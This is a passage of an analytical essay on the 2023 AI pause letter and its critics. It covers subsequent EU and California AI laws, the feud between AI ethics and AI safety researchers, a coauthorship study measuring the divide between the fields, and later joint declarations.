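The critics' most distinctive demand is a voice for the people most affected, but it is also their vaguest. A few researchers have tried to put it into practice. Data Workers' Inquiry, which published Asia's account of his work, has supported 19 data workers in six countries as they investigate their own workplaces. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) has five members of the African Content Moderators Union among its authors. These projects produce better evidence, but they don't give workers a vote on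 any decisions. GIZ, Germany's development agency, notes in *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) that sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia are crucial to AI but still absent from policy discussion about workers' welfare.

### What a pause would have changed

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote on AI Snake Oil that a pause on new development "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models". This was true of most of the harms the critics listed. A pause would not have paid illustrators or Kenyan labellers, and Grok did not need to be more capable than GPT-4, the letter's threshold, to make its pictures.

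The drafters had a partial answer, since they wanted laboratories to spend the pause making existing systems safer and more accurate. But workers at Sama had been labelling descriptions of child abuse to make a chatbot safer, a job OpenAI defended as a "necessary step". Six months of work on the safety of existing models could well have meant more of this labour on the same terms. To avoid making this harm worse, a pause would have needed to include a labour standard.

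The case for a pause as a check on corporate power is stronger than the critics allowed. If the AI Now Institute was right that the size of the models keeps small firms out, a limit on size would take away the biggest companies' main advantage. Universities and smaller firms could catch up during the pause. A pause would also have established that a public authority can tell these companies to stop, which would matter in any later negotiation about wages, data or safety. The Future of Life Institute later made a related point, writing that "the haste and competitiveness of a handful of companies" should not deny people AI's benefits.

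Six months is too short for most of this to happen. The firms best placed to catch up with OpenAI in that time were other large companies. The essay *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that the proposal mainly targeted OpenAI and would give its rivals, some of which employed signatories, time to improve their own models. The leading companies would have become more evenly matched, but few others would have joined them. OpenAI would have kept selling ChatGPT and could have spent the money it saved on training to find customers.

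A longer pause, or a permanent limit on computing power, would have restricted the companies much more, but it would also have needed strong enforcement, which would have given the enforcing government more power. For someone mainly worried about concentrated power, competition law is a more direct remedy. It could include rules that stop cloud providers from favouring the AI firms they invest in. Neither the letter's drafters nor its critics proposed such rules.

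### What has become law

No government has adopted the pause. The European Union and California have, however, passed laws that resemble many of the other proposals:

| Law | Main requirement | Closest proposal | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documents on request | Critics' disclosure | August 2025 |
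| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Developers test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Letter's oversight | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, synthetic media | Generators mark their output so that software can detect it | Both | August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software, including AI, are liable for injury and damage | Both, but closer to the critics | 9 December 2026 |
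| California AB 2013 | Developers publish a summary of their training data | Critics' disclosure | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Letter's oversight | January 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously | Critics' liability | January 2026 |
| California SB 942 | Large generators add hidden labels to synthetic media and offer a free detection tool | Both | August 2026 |

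AB 316 closely resembles the critics' sentence about artefacts and builders. It removes only one excuse, the one the critics had feared the letter's language would supply. It does not make a company liable for everything its AI does, because an injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

The disclosure laws give the critics less than they asked for. An artist can learn from a summary what kinds of material a company used, but probably not whether it used her paintings. Under the EU Act, developers share technical details of their models with regulators and with firms that build on the models, but not with the public. xAI still sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data law, although its founder, Elon Musk, had signed the 2023 letter calling for more transparent AI.

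The rules for the largest models resemble the letter more closely, and they set the kind of threshold that Mitchell had found missing from its phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. But developers above these thresholds only have to test, report and plan, and they can continue training without first proving safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

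Enforcement is still at an early stage. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving existing generators extra time to start marking their output. In the United States, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts California's rules under some threat.

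Data workers have gained the least. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, identified a lack of transparency and regulation across the industry. None of the laws in the table sets a wage or limits how much violent material a person must look at in a day. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for gig workers to claim the rights of employees, but only when they work inside the EU. A separate 2024 directive would make very large companies look for labour abuses among their foreign suppliers, and could therefore cover an office in Nairobi. The EU has since narrowed and postponed it.

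## Relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers before and after the exchange

Relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers were already poor before the pause letter appeared in March 2023, though accounts of their quarrel often begin with it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) opens with the letter and the "deeply-felt criticism" it provoked from people who were also trying to make AI less harmful. Nobody has measured whether members of the two groups worked together less after the letter and the reply.

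### The quarrel before 2023

In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, wrote in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the debate had split into two camps and that the split was a mistake. That July the historian David Brock, in an essay on content moderators, mocked "wishful worries", which he defined as "problems that it would be nice to have". Bristow and colleagues list the phrase among the put-downs that AI safety researchers resent.

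Two years later, in July 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post that fear of superintelligence was distracting people from the damage AI was already doing. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers among effective altruists, replied in a post called *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* The title suggests that both sides already knew the distraction argument well twenty months before the pause letter. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote their paper on risk factors partly to get the two groups to read each other's work. The same year, Gebru wrote an article in Wired attacking effective altruism's influence on AI safety.

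In her thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson traces the split much further back, to two theories of knowledge. Functionalists judge a mind or a machine by what it does, so for them a model that behaves intelligently is intelligent. Constructivists think people build knowledge together in particular societies, so they ask who chose the test questions and whose values the answers reflect. Johnson finds early versions of both views among scientists at the Macy conferences on feedback and control, held between 1946 and 1953. She thinks functionalists then dominated the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where artificial intelligence got its name.

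Johnson's theory fits the argument over GPT-4's exam results, which the model's makers offered as evidence of ability while Narayanan and Kapoor asked what the exams measured. It fits Geoffrey Hinton less well. He made his name in neural network research, which by Johnson's own account drew on constructivist ideas about learning in the 1980s, yet he became the most famous scientist to warn of machines taking over. People also can't use a theory of knowledge to decide whether to worry more about biased lending or about extinction. Johnson offers hers as only one way of looking at the dispute.

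### From Hinton's remark to the British summit

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He left Google at the start of May 2023, after ten years there, and began to warn publicly that AI might soon outsmart people. On CNN, Jake Tapper asked him about Gebru, whom Google had forced out while Hinton worked there. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Hinton answered that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

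Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build vision software for military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google pushed her out, but Google says she chose to go. She called Hinton's remark "stunning" and said she heard it as "Those aren't existential to me." She also mocked his "autumn-years redemption tour", because he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks much earlier in their careers. Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was also upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of power at Google.

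Part of this disagreement is about the word "existential". According to Bristow and colleagues, AI safety researchers use it for the extinction of humanity, while AI ethics researchers also apply it to dangers that could destroy a particular person or community. A wrongful arrest can ruin someone's life without causing human extinction, so Hinton and Whittaker could both have been right.

The complaint about solidarity is harder to settle. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that Gebru had been one of the only Black women at Google Research, and Whittaker thought it significant that the people who raised concerns earliest, and suffered for it, were mostly women, particularly women of colour. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case. He also restated his view more carefully, saying that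 he still thought smarter machines replacing people was the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". That should have reassured anyone who thought he regarded bias as trivial, but it came too late for those who had wanted an eminent colleague's support in 2020.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Hinton, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it. Bender responded on Twitter with a jibe at "the AI bros", according to Goudarzi. Goudarzi asked why companies kept improving a technology they feared so gravely, and wrote that AI "isn't a natural disaster, like a tsunami" and that perhaps it was time to put the brakes on. FLI had asked for this two months earlier. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team until Musk bought the company, similarly told Rolling Stone that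 the executives were saying they would build something that could kill everyone and that only they had the skill to deal with it.

The extinction statement did not commit its signatories to any action, so it may have done more than the pause letter to convince the critics that warnings of catastrophe were a form of advertising.

In her July essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety, arguing that the two groups had never been one. She is right about this. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of control, so the pause letter could not have split a single community. But separate communities can still become more hostile to each other, and Bender did not try to prevent that in her essay. She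 suggested that members of the elite worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them before it harms everyone else.

Johnson took part in what she calls the "AI Twitter wars" of 2023. In *Measuring the Machine*, she recalls that factions "closed ranks" and left little room for dialogue, and that some arguments ended in personal confrontations in public. Although she thought 2023 was exceptionally bad, she dates these debates to both 2022 and 2023, so she did not think the trouble began with the letter.

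By autumn the two groups were competing for governments' attention. In October Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington. Critics saw the same influence in London, where Rishi Sunak's government was preparing its AI Safety Summit. Two days before the summit opened, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to Sunak that it was a missed opportunity and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In a speech in London on the opening day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm does not find that existential. Whittaker had used the word in the same sense six months earlier.

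### What each side holds against the other

Bristow and colleagues wanted to calm the quarrel. They describe what each side says about the other, then argue that the picture of two sides is a caricature.

| Subject | Complaints about AI safety researchers | Complaints about AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | They believe the hype, and put probabilities on disasters without data | They dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments |
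| Motives | They are mostly well-off, highly educated white men who mistake their own worries for humanity's | They accuse people of a corrupt ideology, TESCREAL, by lumping different ideas together |
| Manners | They belittle bias as a "pet issue" and gloat over their press coverage | They use words like "fetish" instead of arguments, and punish people for raising concerns in good faith |
| Resources | They take money, students and officials' attention away from present harms | They exaggerate the imbalance, or imagine it |

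Researchers can test some of these complaints, as Bristow and colleagues urge. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, ran experiments on whether warnings of extinction distract the public. The complaints about manners are harder to test because they rest on particular incidents that outsiders can rarely judge. Bristow and colleagues withheld seven of their references, partly to protect individuals, and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts, because of "the sensitivity of the topic". Relations must have been bad if scholars thought this necessary in September 2024. Nobody wrote a comparable survey in 2022, so it is hard to know how much worse relations had become.

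The argument against the two-camp picture is that people disagree about many separate questions, including whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether those companies profit from talk of extinction, and whether publishing powerful models for anyone to use is dangerous. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Some groups also fit neither camp, such as computer security specialists, open-source programmers and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster.

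Several people in the dispute over the pause letter are also hard to assign to either the ethics or the safety camp. For example, Dori-Hacohen objected to the letter but signed the statement on extinction, and Torres opposes longtermism but wants a moratorium.

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge real differences between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. They think the most basic is over the risk that people will lose control of AI, which AI ethics researchers consider negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. This affects almost all their other disagreements, including how much money the problem deserves and whether people who warn about it are sincere. AI safety researchers also tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while AI ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already badly off. AI ethics researchers generally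 believe that developers can choose what they build, while AI safety researchers put more weight on competition that individuals cannot control.

The argument's weakness is that it shows which combinations of views are possible but not how many people hold them. If nine in ten researchers held the views the stereotypes predict, dividing them into two camps would be a fair simplification. Bristow and colleagues concede that opinions on these questions may be correlated. They fear that the correlation will grow, leaving fewer people with mixed views who can explain each group to the other. They recommend "surprising validators", people who say openly when the other side is right. Narayanan was one when he admitted that he had been wrong to think warnings of catastrophe were a distraction.

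They also mention that, before cooperating, some AI ethics researchers want AI safety researchers to concede that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers would lose very little by conceding this.

### How far apart the researchers work

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide by studying coauthorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed. They scored each author the same way across all of that person's papers, then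 mapped the coauthorship links between the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

Their main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same group. This share is their measure of homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. By their figures, about half the links would have fallen within a group if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to the division.

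Some of that gap is built into the measure. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have written with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Every collaboration between the two groups must therefore include at least one person who has written on both subjects, and Roytburg and Miller must have counted such people on one side or the other. They are wrong to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on safety or on ethics.

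Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had done mixed work, which suggests that the two communities were not sealed off from each other. The bar for "mixed" is low, though, since one paper that mentions fairness would reclassify someone who had written twenty on safety.

Their map of papers is better evidence because it links papers that share an author, which avoids the problem of shared keywords. Homophily was 71.2%, again compared with about half by chance. Safety papers had more links to ethics papers than to one another. This measure also shows a divide, but the same people fairly often write both kinds of paper.

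Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, a co-author's co-author is two steps away, and so on. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same researchers, leaving the co-authorship links unchanged, the figure rose to 21.5%. The two groups are therefore further apart than chance would produce, but more than three-quarters of the pairs fall outside five steps even with random labels.

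The connection between the fields is also less fragile than Roytburg and Miller suggest. They stress that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, account for 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, as most co-author networks depend on a few prolific people, whatever the subject. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose only to 85.8%.

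The study has other limits as a measure of the dispute over the letter. Its safety papers include work on making models withstand misleading inputs, which matters for ordinary products as well as for preventing catastrophe. It leaves out journals, unpublished papers and company reports. People who never write papers together may still read and cite one another.

Most importantly, the study pools six years of papers, so it cannot show whether the gap widened after March 2023. Roytburg and Miller know when each paper appeared and could compare the earlier ones with the later ones. The best cutoff would be some months after the letter, because papers take time to write and review. Without that comparison, nobody can attribute the 83.1% figure to the letter, and Roytburg and Miller don't try to. They cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence of common ground between the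 fields, although the four critics objected to the letter that proposed it.

### Attempts to bring the groups together

FLI published its joint letter with Encode Justice in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. Encode Justice was a promising partner because it began in 2020 as a campaign against the use of algorithms in Californian bail decisions, a typical AI ethics cause. The two organisations have stayed on good terms, and Encode Justice, now called Encode, has endorsed FLI's latest declaration.

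The British summit that the critics attacked also led to cooperation. The governments there commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio in charge. The January 2025 edition has sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, though Roytburg and Miller complain that it neglects bias and fairness. Its contributors include Narayanan, Kapoor and Emma Strubell, whose energy estimates the stochastic parrots paper used. Russell and Mazeika, whose work the pause letter cited, also contributed. Roytburg and Miller's map omits this collaboration because government reports do not appear in conference proceedings.

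The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to end the division by redefining the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that research should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Under this definition, Gebru's study of facial recognition is as much a part of AI safety as work on loss of control. They note that many AI safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice use the term mainly for work on future catastrophes.

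They argue first that the narrower usage poorly describes what the field does. Most technical work on AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained them. Their second argument is that, if the aim is to reduce harm, funders and governments should choose projects and advisers by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A field that considers only catastrophes will overlook some of the best candidates. Such a field also allows companies to talk about safety while they resist rules on their current products.

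Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety should not require applicants to mention catastrophe.

Work on catastrophe might lose out in a merged field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it turned out to prevent the most harm, which they doubt. This repeats the old disagreement, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will rank the same projects differently from someone who puts it at zero, however the field is defined. A merged field would still have to argue about these probabilities, though doing so at its own conferences might be better than doing so on Twitter.

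AI ethics researchers could also have good reason to decline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about power and legitimacy, and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, do not fit naturally into a field that aims to reduce harm. The four critics' demand that the people most affected have a say largely concerns such questions, so part of what they care about most would remain outside AI safety under the new definition.

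The broadest attempt so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI published in March. The Future of Life Institute's own copy gives its origin as a three-day meeting in New Orleans that January. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But many of its other principles resemble the critics' demands of 2023:

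- Developers and deployers are legally liable for defects, and nobody may use an AI system as a "liability shield".
- Companies label synthetic content that people could mistake for human work.
- People can have their personal data deleted from training sets.
- Companies describe their systems' abilities honestly, and AI systems do not claim experiences they lack.
- No company has a monopoly on AI.

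The fourth principle would have ruled out much of what the critics called hype. The declaration also warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a complaint Gebru and Torres had made about the movements they associated with FLI. However, it does not mention racial or sexual bias, the conditions of data workers, or AI's energy use.

The endorsers are a much more varied group than those of the pause letter. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* names the American Federation of Teachers alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Whittaker signed, and so did Acemoglu, whose complaint about superintelligence had exasperated Alexander in 2021. Other signatories include TechEquity, which helped to survey American data workers; Globaia, which published a guide to the paper on TESCREAL; and Effective Altruism Estonia. Signatories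 agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, not necessarily with each one.

The campaign's poll suggests voters see no conflict between the two kinds of remedy. Of 1,004 likely voters, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harm and 69% wanted superintelligence banned until someone proves it safe, so at least 41% must have supported both.

The four critics have apparently not signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* or the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which, by the institute's summary, consists of the same demand for a ban with the same two conditions. In May 2026, DAIR was not among the organisations that had endorsed the declaration, and none of the four was among the prominent individuals at the head of the list. Nor did the institute name any of them among the first signatories when it announced the 2025 statement, although it named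 Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak.

The four do not seem to have published a joint reply to either document, and not signing one is different from rejecting it. They might not sign the statement because they think superintelligence is imaginary, and calling for a ban on it would support the hype. The statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" partly meets their demand that ordinary people should have a say, but only about that technology. The declaration offers them more, but it contains the same ban, and researchers whose work began with racism in AI might not want their names next to Bannon's.

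### Cause, accelerant or symptom

The split predates the exchange of March 2023, since Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already trying to mend it in 2019. The exchange may have made it worse, though. Bristow and colleagues think the tensions became more visible in the eighteen months before they wrote, and mention press coverage, open letters and social media posts. The pause letter and the reply probably contributed, because they attached well-known names to each position and gave journalists a simple story about two camps.

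The effect of the exchange is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. ChatGPT had drawn wide public interest to AI only four months before the letter. Governments then began asking for advice, which gave the two groups something to compete for. A researcher could compare how often each group attacked the other in the months before the letter, in the weeks after it, and after the statement on extinction. If the hostility rose mainly in May and June, Hinton and the Center for AI Safety would deserve more of the blame than FLI.

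The evidence best fits the view that the exchange was a symptom of an older conflict. Gebru had published her main charge against the effective altruists four months before FLI's letter prompted her to repeat it. Whittaker's quarrel with Hinton is even stronger evidence, because he had signed nothing and she was angry about what he had failed to do at Google years earlier. They would probably have quarrelled in May 2023 even if FLI had never written a letter.

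If the exchange did lasting damage, it more likely harmed relations between particular people than cooperation between the fields. Whittaker called Hinton's warnings a distraction, but three years later she endorsed a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence. Two months after the declaration came out, Bender was still dismissing companies' warnings about their own products.
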